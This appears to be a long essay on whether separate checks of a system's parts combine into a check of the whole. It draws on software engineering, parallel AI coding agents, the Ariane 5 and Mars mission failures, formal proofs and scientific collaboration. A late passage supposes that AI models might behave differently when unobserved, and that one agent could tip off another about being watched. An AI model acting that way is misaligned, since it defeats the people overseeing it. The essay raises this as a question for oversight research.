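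The sample is small, and its volunteer projects are all large and successful. Because firms rarely publish their code, some of the programs in the right-hand column are ones that a firm later made public or that a small team wrote under an open licence. It is also unclear whether volunteers write separable code because they are scattered, or whether only separable programs attract many volunteers.

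These results seem to conflict with Colfer and Baldwin's finding that open projects support the mirroring hypothesis least, but the two studies measured different things. MacCormack and colleagues examined whether loosely organised groups write programs whose parts are more loosely linked, while most of the studies Colfer and Baldwin reviewed examined whether the people who communicate are the ones whose parts depend on each other. Colfer and Baldwin suggest that contributors to open projects have less need to talk because they can coordinate through the code. Anyone can read all of the code, change a piece and run the program to see what happens, so open projects don't show that people can work well on parts in isolation.

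### When people and parts do not match

MacCormack and colleagues summarise three studies of what happens when communication does not follow the links between parts. Marcelo Cataldo and colleagues (2006) found that people on a software project finished tasks faster when their communication matched the links between components. Changes took longer if they involved files that tended to change along with others. Manuel Sosa, Steven Eppinger and Craig Rowles (2004) found that communication on a jet engine project mostly followed the important interfaces. Mismatches were more likely when a link crossed a boundary in the organisation or between engine systems. A study of a car project found higher quality in subsystems whose teams had matched their communication to the technical links.

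These are correlations, each from a single project. A difficult component might both slow a team down and make it harder to know whom to talk to. If so, more communication would help less than it appears to.

*Why do product and organizational architectures misalign* followed a business program through 13 versions over 60 months. Links between modules that had no matching tie between developers became more common when tasks were routine, when developers worked in different places, and as a deadline approached. The effect of routine may be a warning for reviewers, since people might stop asking about links in their most familiar work.

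In 1990, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described a more serious failure among makers of photolithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto computer chips. A different firm took the lead each time a new generation of equipment appeared. The new designs changed how the components fitted together, but the leading firms had organised their teams and problem-solving around the old arrangement. According to Colfer and Baldwin, these firms struggled even to see the advantages of the new designs.

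An oversight scheme could fail in the same way if it divides each new plan into the same parts as the last one. Reviewers might recognise and approve every part but miss a danger that comes from a new connection between parts that used to be independent.

### Systems that learn from data

In an ordinary program, people decide which parts should depend on each other, whereas training a machine-learning system sets the weights of all its inputs together. In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up the result as "changing anything changes everything".

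Changing one input to a system can change the best weight for another. Suppose a system estimates a room's temperature from two equally accurate thermometers whose errors are independent. The best estimate gives each a weight of 0.5. If someone replaces the first thermometer with one whose typical error is half as large, the best weights become 0.8 and 0.2, because they are proportional to one over the square of the error. The second thermometer's weight falls by more than half although that thermometer hasn't changed, so a reviewer who had approved the old weight would have to check it again. Real systems can have thousands of inputs.

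One remedy is to train several models separately and combine their predictions. But Sculley and colleagues warned that improving one model can make the combined result worse if its remaining errors become more similar to the other models' errors. Someone testing that model by itself would see only the improvement. They also suggested monitoring the system's predictions for unexpected changes, which checks the whole system.

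### Sixteen agents and one compiler

Software developers now divide code among AI agents as well as people. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents worked on shared code without a coordinator and without messaging each other. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, and any other agent that tried to claim the same task had to pick a different one. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost about $20,000. The resulting compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

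The work was easy to divide while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. Once it passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different small program, such as the SQLite database, to compile. But when they moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes, so they did no better than one agent would have.

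Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that already handled the kernel correctly. A test program compiled a small random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its selection correctly. If the kernel failed, the fault was in that selection, and the test program could narrow it down by recompiling some of those files with GCC. Different agents could then find and fix different bugs.

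This approach assumes that a fault shows up in a single file when everything around it is correct. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents had to search further to find them. With 1,000 files there are 499,500 possible pairs, although a good search would not have to try them all.

One failure involved a limit on total code size. On some computers, the first stage of starting Linux runs in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for this code. The new compiler could produce correct code for this stage, but that code took up over 60 kilobytes. The agents never solved this problem, so the compiler relies on GCC for that stage.

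*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner also concluded that design and long-term maintenance become more important as AI automates more of the programming. Carlini's account does not compare the result with that of a single agent given the same budget. The task was also favourable, because high-quality compiler tests already existed and GCC provided a reference for how correct output behaves. No such reference exists for a new factory plan or for the safety of a new AI model.

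The agents also often broke existing features when they added new ones, and Carlini had to introduce stricter automatic tests to prevent this. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes similar problems in other projects. In one case, one agent wrote a program and another wrote tests for it without a complete description of the functions they were supposed to share. In another, an agent replaced files that the main agent thought it understood. The program still passed its official test, so a check of the final result would not have revealed that the main agent was wrong about the code.

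### Changes that pass alone and fail together

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives a small example of two correct changes that together produce a wrong program. A shop's software reads prices from a database. The first programmer speeds up the software by keeping a copy of each price after the first lookup, and changes the existing update function so that it deletes the copy when the price changes. Meanwhile, a second programmer adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database, without deleting the copies. If someone looks up a price of 100 and the new function then lowers it to 80, the next customer still sees 100.

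Each change is correct for the program its author started from. The changes affect different lines, so the usual tool for merging code reports no conflict. But the first programmer's change requires every price update to delete the stored copy, and the second programmer had no way of knowing this. The problem arises from the two changes together, so a reviewer who saw only one of them could not have caught it.

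Xia and colleagues tested how often AI agents cause such failures. They took 12 functions from Django, a widely used web framework, and changed them in ways that would break any code written for the old versions. An agent that had not seen the change then wrote code that used the functions. In 105 of 108 runs, the changed function and the new code passed their tests separately but failed together. A message that accurately described the finished change prevented the failure in 89 of the 108.

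But when the researchers took 417 pairs of real changes from Django's history and had agents write them again, only one of 834 runs had such a failure. At first they counted many more, because they tested each change alone on only its own task's tests but tested the combination on both sets. A change that broke the other task's test by itself therefore looked like an interaction between the two changes.

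The 97% figure applies to changes that the researchers designed to cause trouble, so it does not measure how common the problem is. The figure for real changes may be too low, because people had already reviewed and accepted those changes and may have removed conflicts. Neither figure measures how often agents working in parallel would break each other's code before anyone reviewed it.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of requests from people who don't know about each other. For example, one person might want a list to ignore capital letters when sorting, while the other wants the option of reverse order. Both requests involve the same line of code. One agent could satisfy both, but two agents may each replace the line in a way that undoes the other's change. The paper calls such pairs contradictory,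 although a joint solution always exists. In complementary pairs, the two changes have to share an interface, such as the format in which one function passes data to another.

The table gives the share of tasks in which Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than Carlini's, satisfied both requests.

| How the agents worked | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
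| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, aware of each other but unable to talk | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, sending messages freely | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents at once, agreeing changes at set points | 22% | 71% |
| Two agents at once, with messages and each other's full request | 56% | 83% |

Six combinations of other models and software showed the same drop between the first and third rows. Local tests did not fix the problem either. With the correct tests, a single Opus 4.8 agent solved 98% of the contradictory tasks, but two agents that each had the tests for their own request solved only 38%. Across the parallel set-ups, both halves passed their own tests in 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks. On complementary tasks, 53% of the failures came from changes that merged without conflict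 but were inconsistent in a name, the data format or how to use a function.

The last row suggests that missing context caused most of the loss, because agents that knew both requests did almost as well as a single agent. But each of those agents had been given the whole task, which defeats the purpose of splitting it. With thousands of requests, nobody could show every agent all of them.

More information about past work could also do harm. Agents that worked in turn and could see who had made each earlier edit overwrote the previous agent's work in 30% of hand-offs, compared with 15% when they saw only the current code. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents often judged the other agent's edits against the request they had been given themselves, treated the edits as failed attempts, and replaced them. Agents that didn't know where the code came from sometimes built on it as if it had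 always been there.

Another approach is to plan the order of work in advance. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats these collisions as a scheduling problem, in which an agent should not start writing code for an interface that another agent is about to change. A schedule can prevent these collisions only if the planner knows which tasks depend on each other.

### What reviewers notice when they look at a change

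Programmers usually review new code as a "diff", a list of the lines added, removed or changed. This is close to a local check, although reviewers can usually open the rest of the program. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that reviewers may easily spot obvious mistakes in the changed lines, but that traditional tools don't show which other parts of the program depend on those lines. It also cites a finding from Microsoft that only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to possible defects.

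Many problems are hard to recognise from a diff alone. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) examined proposed changes in which human reviewers had raised a problem, and classified them by where the evidence of that problem could be found. The diff was enough in 34% of the changes, while the rest also required understanding unchanged code in the same file or in other files. These figures cover only problems that reviewers noticed, so problems that are harder to see from a diff may be more common than they suggest.

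Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, searched 92,042 review comments on code that AI agents had proposed. About 6.5% of the comments named existing code outside the change, though the automatic method missed many such references. In one comment, for example, a reviewer recommended a function from a file the agent had not touched. In programs with ten times as many files, the odds that a comment included such a reference were about 1.35 times as high, which would raise a share of 6.5% to about 8.6%. Code written by people showed a similar pattern. The study counts what reviewers mention, so it can't show how often they overlook relevant code.

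Reviewers may also have trouble finding what they need. In the user study for *CG-Diff* (2026), people who reviewed code on GitHub had to search by hand for the places that used a changed function. One spent a long time looking for a function and gave up. The new tool let reviewers click from a function to the places that used it. This should help with missing context, but it would not have revealed the problem with the shop's prices, because the function that stored copies and the function that updated many prices never called each other and were connected only through the database.

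AI reviewers often have trouble choosing which code to read. In *SWE-PRBench*, giving models more of the surrounding code made them worse at finding problems that can only be found by reading that code. *AACR-Bench* (2026) found that when a search tool supplied irrelevant code, models reliably caught only problems visible in the diff, such as spelling mistakes and poor style. The paper suggests letting AI reviewers look up code as they need it.

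*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) gave AI reviewers a full record of how another agent wrote the code, in addition to the diff and the rest of the program. The share of known review comments that they reproduced rose only from 23.0% to 25.9%, and it fell slightly for code by one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers opened only about a tenth of the record, so they may have missed useful parts. Giving reviewers access to the whole is therefore not enough if they don't know where to look.

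## Accidents in which every part passed its check, and proofs whose parts do combine

Programmers can usually run a whole program before anyone depends on it, but the first complete test of a rocket or space probe is often its flight. Beforehand, engineers test the parts, simulate the rest and rely on their knowledge of how everything fits together. When a mission fails, official investigators reconstruct what each team knew and what it left out.

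### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 30 seconds after lift-off on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to two parts that each worked as specified. An inertial unit measured the rocket's movements, and a main computer used those measurements to steer the engine nozzles.

The unit's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One of its functions aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this allowed a quick restart if someone halted the countdown at the last moment. The function served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the engineers preferred not to change software that worked.

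The function converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that can hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 4 could not reach this limit during those 40 seconds. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit. The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error, so it did. Its identical backup had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

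The supplier had tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 would need. But it never tested the unit on Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. Other engineers simulated complete flights, but they replaced the real units with software models, partly because they considered the units fully qualified by the supplier's earlier tests.

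This is mainly a case of missing context, since the supplier could not tell whether the number would fit without knowing the trajectory. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they believed those values would stay within safe limits. A backup unit helps when hardware fails at random, but here both units ran the same software and received much the same measurements, so they shared the error.

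### Mars Climate Orbiter

In September 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because two programs on the ground used different units. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), one program calculated how hard the spacecraft's small thrusters had pushed and gave the answers in pound-seconds. The other read them as newton-seconds when it estimated the spacecraft's path. The navigators therefore underestimated each push by a factor of 4.45.

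The interface specification explicitly required newton-seconds, and the navigators assumed that the file followed it. The investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the first program from end to end against the specification.

Another assumption did go unstated. The navigators expected the orbiter to behave much like an earlier spacecraft with symmetrical solar panels. The orbiter's panels were lopsided, so sunlight turned it, and it had to fire its thrusters 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to cancel this effect by flipping the spacecraft every day, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators. These choices interacted, because dropping the flips made any mistake about the thrusters matter much more. The result was also a flaw of the whole, since many small errors added up over the nine-month journey. The navigators had aimed to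 pass 226 kilometres above Mars. The orbiter came within about 57 kilometres, and it needed at least 80 to survive.

The spacecraft calculated the pushes correctly, in metric units, and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. They noticed that something was wrong within a week of first using the faulty files. However, they could measure the spacecraft's speed directly only along the line towards Earth, and most of each push went sideways. They also discussed the problem by email instead of using the formal procedure for reporting anomalies. NASA's Edward Weiler said afterwards, in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, that the problem was the failure of the checks that should have found the error, "not the error" itself.

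### Mars Polar Lander

Ten weeks later, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander too. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, concludes that the lander probably switched off its engines 40 metres above the ground.

Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect touchdown. When the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up, the sensors often gave a false signal for 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software checked the sensors every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row, so a false signal could easily be recorded as a touchdown. The software did not act on the sensors until the lander was 40 metres up, but it kept the earlier record. It would therefore have shut down the engines as soon as the lander reached that height. The lander would then have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second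 instead of 2.4.

The engineers who tested the legs had seen the false signals, but the people who wrote the software did not know about them. A higher-level document prohibited using the sensor data until shortly before landing, but the software requirements omitted this instruction, which didn't mention false signals anyway. Under a separate requirement, the software had to start reading the sensors early to keep the processor's workload steady. Each choice made sense by itself, but the early readings meant that the software could record the false signals. One extra line of code, which clears the record, fixed the problem for the next lander.

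The reviewers also came very close to finding the fault. After the loss of the orbiter, a team of more than 50 experts listed ways the landing could fail, including a false touchdown signal. The contractor described how it had designed and tested the software, and the team accepted that description without examining the code.

JPL could not confirm the cause because the lander sent no data during its descent, and JPL judged six other explanations plausible. Not every part had passed a good check, either. The review board rated the pre-launch verification of 44 functions and found it inadequate for 14, including touchdown sensing, though it found the separate tests of unfolding the legs adequate.

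### Is safety a property of the parts?

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a system, not of its components. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but whether that is safe depends on everything around it. A valve that opens under pressure may prevent an explosion in one plant and release poison in another. She cites the Mars Polar Lander as an accident in which no component failed. Its sensors produced false signals, which was normal for those sensors, and the software responded to them as its designers had intended.

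Leveson therefore recommends starting from the losses people want to prevent and working out what each part must and must not do to prevent them. The parts include operators and managers as well as machines. On this view, it is a mistake to start by approving the components one by one and then add up the approvals.

One reply is that better interface specifications would have caught all three faults, and the Ariane case supports this. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board said that if the unit's documents had declared its limits, someone could have seen that Ariane 5's trajectory exceeded them. It recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption the flight software makes about the values it receives. A reviewer could compare one limit with one planned value without understanding the rest of the rocket.

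The reply is weaker for the orbiter, because its specification gave the right units and someone needed to check that the program followed it. For the lander, someone needed to realise that a signal lasting a few hundredths of a second mattered to the programmers. A rule that engineers must write down everything important would not have told the leg team that this signal was important.

Leveson's argument and the reply are largely compatible. People can analyse the whole system to find out what the interfaces should contain, and may then be able to check the parts separately. The harder disagreement is over how much anyone can find out in advance.

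The three accidents show how separate checks can fail, but not how often, because investigators study missions that failed. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board notes that reviews in a programme the size of Ariane 5 deal successfully with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures", and those don't get inquiry reports. Estimating a failure rate would require a comparison with similar projects that divided the work in the same way and succeeded.

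### Proving each part on stated assumptions

Assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists developed mainly from the 1980s, is a method for checking the parts of a system separately while accounting for the connections between them. Each component has an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its own behaviour. One proof shows that the component meets its guarantee as long as the assumption holds, and another shows that the rest of the system makes the assumption true.

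In a much simplified example, a rocket has two components. A measuring unit reports the rocket's movements once a second, but works only while the sideways speed is below 100 metres per second. A steering program uses the reports to control the engines. Sₖ means that the sideways speed has stayed below the limit up to second k, and Rₖ means that all reports up to second k are correct.

1. The unit's engineers prove that if Sₖ is true, then Rₖ is true.
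2. The steering engineers prove that if Rₖ is true, then Sₖ₊₁ is true.
3. Someone confirms S₁, which is easy because the rocket is still on the launch pad.

These three results combine into a chain:

S₁ → R₁ → S₂ → R₂ → S₃ → …

The speed therefore stays below the limit for the whole flight, and every report is correct. The teams only need to agree on what S and R mean, and neither needs to see the other's design.

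The second proof needs its one-second step. Without it, the teams would have shown only that the reports are correct if the speed is low, and that the speed is low if the reports are correct. Both statements also hold for a rocket that is going too fast with wrong reports, so together they would not rule out that failure. Similarly, Ariane's supplier and simulation team each relied on work that someone else was supposed to have done. If the steering engineers had been required to prove the second result for Ariane 5, they would have failed, because the planned trajectory went past the unit's limit.

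### Two secure parts and an insecure whole

Some properties can hold for each of two components but fail when someone connects them. The computer scientist Daryl McCullough showed this for a form of confidentiality in the late 1980s. A system is confidential in this sense if whatever an outsider sees could also have happened had the system received different secret messages.

His counterexample uses two components that count secret messages. The first sends secret messages at random times and counts every one it sends or receives. At some point it sends a public signal that it has stopped counting, then publicly outputs whether the total was odd or even. An outsider who sees "odd" learns nothing about how many messages came in, because the messages sent could have made the total odd whatever the number received. The second component works the same way, except that it stops counting when it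 receives a public signal.

Now suppose an engineer connects the two components so that each sends all its secret messages to the other. The first component's announcement is the second one's signal to stop. The first also receives secret messages from outside.

| | Messages between the two | Messages from outside | Total | Public answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 6 | 1 | 7 | odd |
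| Second component | 6 | 0 | 6 | even |

If no messages came from outside, the two answers would always match, so an outsider who hears different answers knows that at least one secret message has arrived. When the first component runs alone, its random outgoing messages hide the incoming ones. When the two are connected, the second component counts those outgoing messages, and its public answer makes them useless for hiding the incoming ones.

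Assume-guarantee reasoning works well for a rule such as a speed limit, which people can check against a single flight. But confidentiality depends on both what happened and what else could have happened, and connecting two systems can rule out some of the alternatives. McCullough proposed a stricter condition that still holds when systems are connected. However, some components that would be confidential on their own fail it, including the second one here.

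### When referees could not finish

Mathematicians have always relied on lemmas, intermediate results that others can use from the statement alone, without repeating the proof. This works only if someone has checked the proof properly, and that checking can be too much work for people.

In 1611, Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, the share filled by oranges stacked in a pyramid. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with the help of his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and a very large number of computer calculations. A panel of 12 referees spent several years checking it. They reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but that they could not check all the calculations and had no energy left to continue. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof in 2005.

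Hales had meanwhile started a project to write the whole argument in a form that a computer could check step by step. He and his colleagues finished in 2014. Their main theorem was that Kepler's conjecture is true if a long list of inequalities holds and a certain catalogue of graphs is complete, which is the same shape as an assume-guarantee proof. The team proved the inequalities separately, using about 5,000 hours of processor time across many machines. They proved the catalogue complete in a different proof-checking program, so they had to translate its statement by hand, and people still had to check that the two versions meant the same thing.

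AI systems can now produce proofs of this kind at a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, whose original 129-page proof had taken people months to verify. Claude wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes the software that made this possible after early attempts failed. The software arranges exact mathematical statements in a tree linked by Lean proofs. Many agents can work on different statements at once, and each can use a finished theorem without knowing how another agent proved it.

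Lean rejects any step in which an agent uses a result in a way that its statement doesn't support. The coding agents, by contrast, agreed on who would edit which lines and still produced a program that failed.

### What people must still judge about the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to read it, but a computer checked every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the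 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that his own computer checks confirmed both that proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after it.

Nobody has to read either version to know that its conclusion follows, but people must still judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. A computer can't settle this by checking the proof, and more checkers wouldn't help because they would all check the same statement.

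Such mistakes are easy to make. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which can't be negative. Someone who forgets this can prove a true theorem that differs from the one they had in mind. A statement can also apply to nothing. If it begins "for every natural number below zero", Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because there are no such numbers.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the difficult part is the zeta function. It starts from a sum,

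ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which has a finite value only when the real part of s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to all other complex numbers except 1. The hypothesis says that wherever this extended function equals zero, the real part of s is ½, apart from known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

Lean's mathematical library defines the extended function in a technical way, but a reviewer doesn't have to rely on that definition. The library also contains proofs that the function equals the sum where the sum is finite, and that it is smooth (in the sense used for complex numbers) everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a mathematician can check two short theorems and a statement of a few lines, and leave the millions of other lines to the computer. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is even easier to check, because it uses only whole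 numbers, addition and powers.

### What the proofs about 123 libraries cover

Programs are harder to specify than theorems, and proving them correct used to take years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) estimates that the work took about 20 person-years for seL4, the core of a small operating system, and about three for a compiler called CompCert. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in work Anthropic did with a partner called Theorem.

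The project started from existing fuzz tests, so it did not have to write a new specification for each library. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software automatically turned these tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. The proofs run to about 180 million lines in the proof language Rocq. A typical compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

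According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover 239 test programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Each proof shows that the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

A library could still return a wrong answer without crashing, unless the test happened to check for it. The proofs also don't cover functions that no test program uses, and they depend on the model matching the real machine. Most importantly for anyone combining parts, an application may call a library in an order or with settings that the library's tests didn't cover. A programmer who relies on the proof in that case repeats what happened with Ariane 5, which used a working unit outside the conditions it was designed for.

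In one case, the project also proved that code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for a common compression format, which is a much stronger guarantee than the absence of crashes. The proof was possible because people had already written down exactly what the code should do.

### Which human questions can be put in this form

Local checks combine reliably when the interface is complete and explicit, and when the property itself survives combination. Some everyday questions can meet these conditions. Before the review of the battery factory, the owners could have written a rule for the delays after a vapour leak:

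sensor delay + walking time + fan delay ≤ 5 minutes

They could then have allowed two minutes for the sensor, one for the walk and two for the fans, and each reviewer could have checked one limit independently. The manager would have rejected the duty post because it was two minutes from the switch. Load limits for a bridge, maximum doses of a drug and rules about who may open which files can take a similar form.

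But the factory's rule works only if the figure of five minutes is right, and that depends on someone's understanding of how the vapour spreads. Nothing forces the list of rules to be complete, either. Lean rejects a proof that relies on an unstated assumption, but a factory can run on unstated assumptions until one turns out to be false. Physical parts can also affect each other in undocumented ways, as the workers' breath affected the dry air.

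Other questions have no agreed exact statement. Experts can't yet define safety for a new AI model as exactly as they can state the Riemann hypothesis. They could replace the question of whether the model is safe with narrower ones, such as whether an AI agent can ever delete files outside a certain folder. A proof that it can't would be valuable, but someone would still have to judge how much of the original question the narrower ones cover.

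Even an exact statement might not be enough. Developers want to know whether a model behaves the same way when it believes nobody is watching. Checking this, like checking confidentiality, means comparing what a system did with what it would have done in other circumstances. Two AI agents that each pass such a test alone might fail it together, for example if one agent's messages revealed to the other whether it was being watched.

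## Evidence from science: specialists who cannot check one another

A proof checker can't verify most scientific conclusions. Scientists build on results from fields they never trained in, usually without testing them, and science still makes progress. Its history is a long record of people combining work that none of them could judge as a whole.

### A paper that no single author could assess

In 1983, 99 physicists published a three-and-a-half-page paper about charmed particles, which exist for far less than a billionth of a second. The philosopher John Hardwig used it in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) to show how much scientists rely on one another. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then searched more than two million pictures and found 47 events involving charmed particles.

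One of the authors, William Bugg, told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it. They also could not have designed and built the equipment.

Hardwig reduces such cases to a chain of five people:

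1. A knows that m is true.
2. B knows that n is true.
3. C knows that A knows m, and that m implies o.
4. D knows that B knows n and that C knows o, and that n and o together imply p.
5. E knows that D knows p.

No one in this chain has all the evidence for p. According to Hardwig, either D and E know p without having the evidence, and perhaps without fully understanding p, or only the five people together know p.

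Whoever combines the answers in an oversight scheme is in D's position. D can check that n and o imply p, but has to trust B and C about n and o. D could ask someone else whether C is reliable, but would then have to trust that person too. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, describe trust as the glue that holds this kind of research together.

Hardwig thinks that such trust is often more rational than working out the answer alone, because a layperson's own view would be less informed. But a layperson who raises an objection has to let the expert decide whether it is a good one. The doubts laypeople can assess themselves are mostly about the expert as a person, such as whether the expert has an interest in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig adds that bias matters less among equals, who can test one another's arguments.

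People running an oversight scheme can place this kind of trust in its human reviewers, who have training and a track record. Trusting the AI system that did the work is much harder, because they are often trying to find out whether that system is honest and competent.

### Rival approaches and parts of one argument

Scientists also divide their labour by trying different approaches to the same problem, which is much safer than dividing one argument among specialists. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They have two methods, and everyone agrees that the first is more promising. If N chemists are available and n of them use the first method, the chance that someone finds the structure is

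p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + p₂(1 − e^(−k(N−n)))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' chances of success with unlimited effort, and k is how quickly adding people raises a method's chance of success. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes at most one method can work.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, with p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.2. If each chemist picks the more promising method, all 20 use the first one, and their chance of success is 58.9%. If 12 use the first method and eight use the second, the chance rises to 78.5%. The last few chemists to join the first method add very little to its chance of success, so they would do more good on the second.

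Kitcher shows that selfish motives can help here. If the chemists want a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it, some will move to the less crowded method to improve their odds. Without anyone planning it, they settle at 15 on one method and five on the other, which gives a 76.0% chance of success, nearly as good as the best division.

When scientists pursue rival methods, their chances of success add up because any one method is enough. When specialists each supply part of a single argument, it usually depends on every part, so each extra specialist is one more person who could be wrong. The benefits of pursuing rival ideas are therefore poor evidence that people can safely divide one argument.

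Kitcher also assumes that any answer is "recognizably either correct or incorrect", so a failed method does little harm. People need scalable oversight for answers they can't recognise as correct or incorrect. A developer could still have several teams assess an AI model by unrelated methods. If the teams disagreed, the developer would learn that at least one was wrong, although their agreement would be weaker evidence if they shared an assumption.

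One of Kitcher's historical examples shows the risk of giving every specialist a veto. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could be strong enough to move continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway, and continents did turn out to move. A scheme that rejected any theory opposed by one qualified field would have rejected continental drift.

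### Narrower experts in larger teams

Kitcher's chemists can switch methods freely. *Diversity, rationality, and the division of cognitive labor* instead assumes that scientists have fixed skills and look for problems that suit them. It argues that this assumption better explains why scientists increasingly work together.

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, measured how specialisation has changed among inventors. An inventor has to learn what is already known before adding to it, and there is more to learn in each generation. Across 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 areas of technology. Inventors who worked alone also became less likely to change fields from one patent to the next. Jones interprets this as a 6% increase in specialisation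 every ten years.

To measure how much knowledge lies behind a patent, Jones counted the earlier patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with higher counts had larger teams, and their inventors changed fields less often. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. But inventors in nearly every field got their first patent at about 29. Those in fields with more prior knowledge apparently specialize more narrowly and rely more on colleagues, rather than training for longer.

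Jones gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out its architecture but didn't really know how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and may have been the only person in the world who could.

If reviewers are becoming narrower in the same way, a plan of a given breadth will need more of them, and more of its connections will fall outside any single reviewer's field. However, changing fields is only a rough measure of specialisation, and the data stop in 1999.

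Larger teams also have to coordinate. In 2005, Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler reported on 62 research projects funded by the US National Science Foundation, many of which involved several disciplines and universities. Projects spread over more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer results. Having more disciplines was less of a problem than having more universities.

Cummings and Kiesler (2007) studied 491 projects in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*. Projects that clearly divided responsibility for tasks and passed knowledge between investigators did better at producing new knowledge, creating tools and training students. Projects with more universities coordinated less in these ways and had fewer of these results, and the lack of coordination statistically accounted for the difference.

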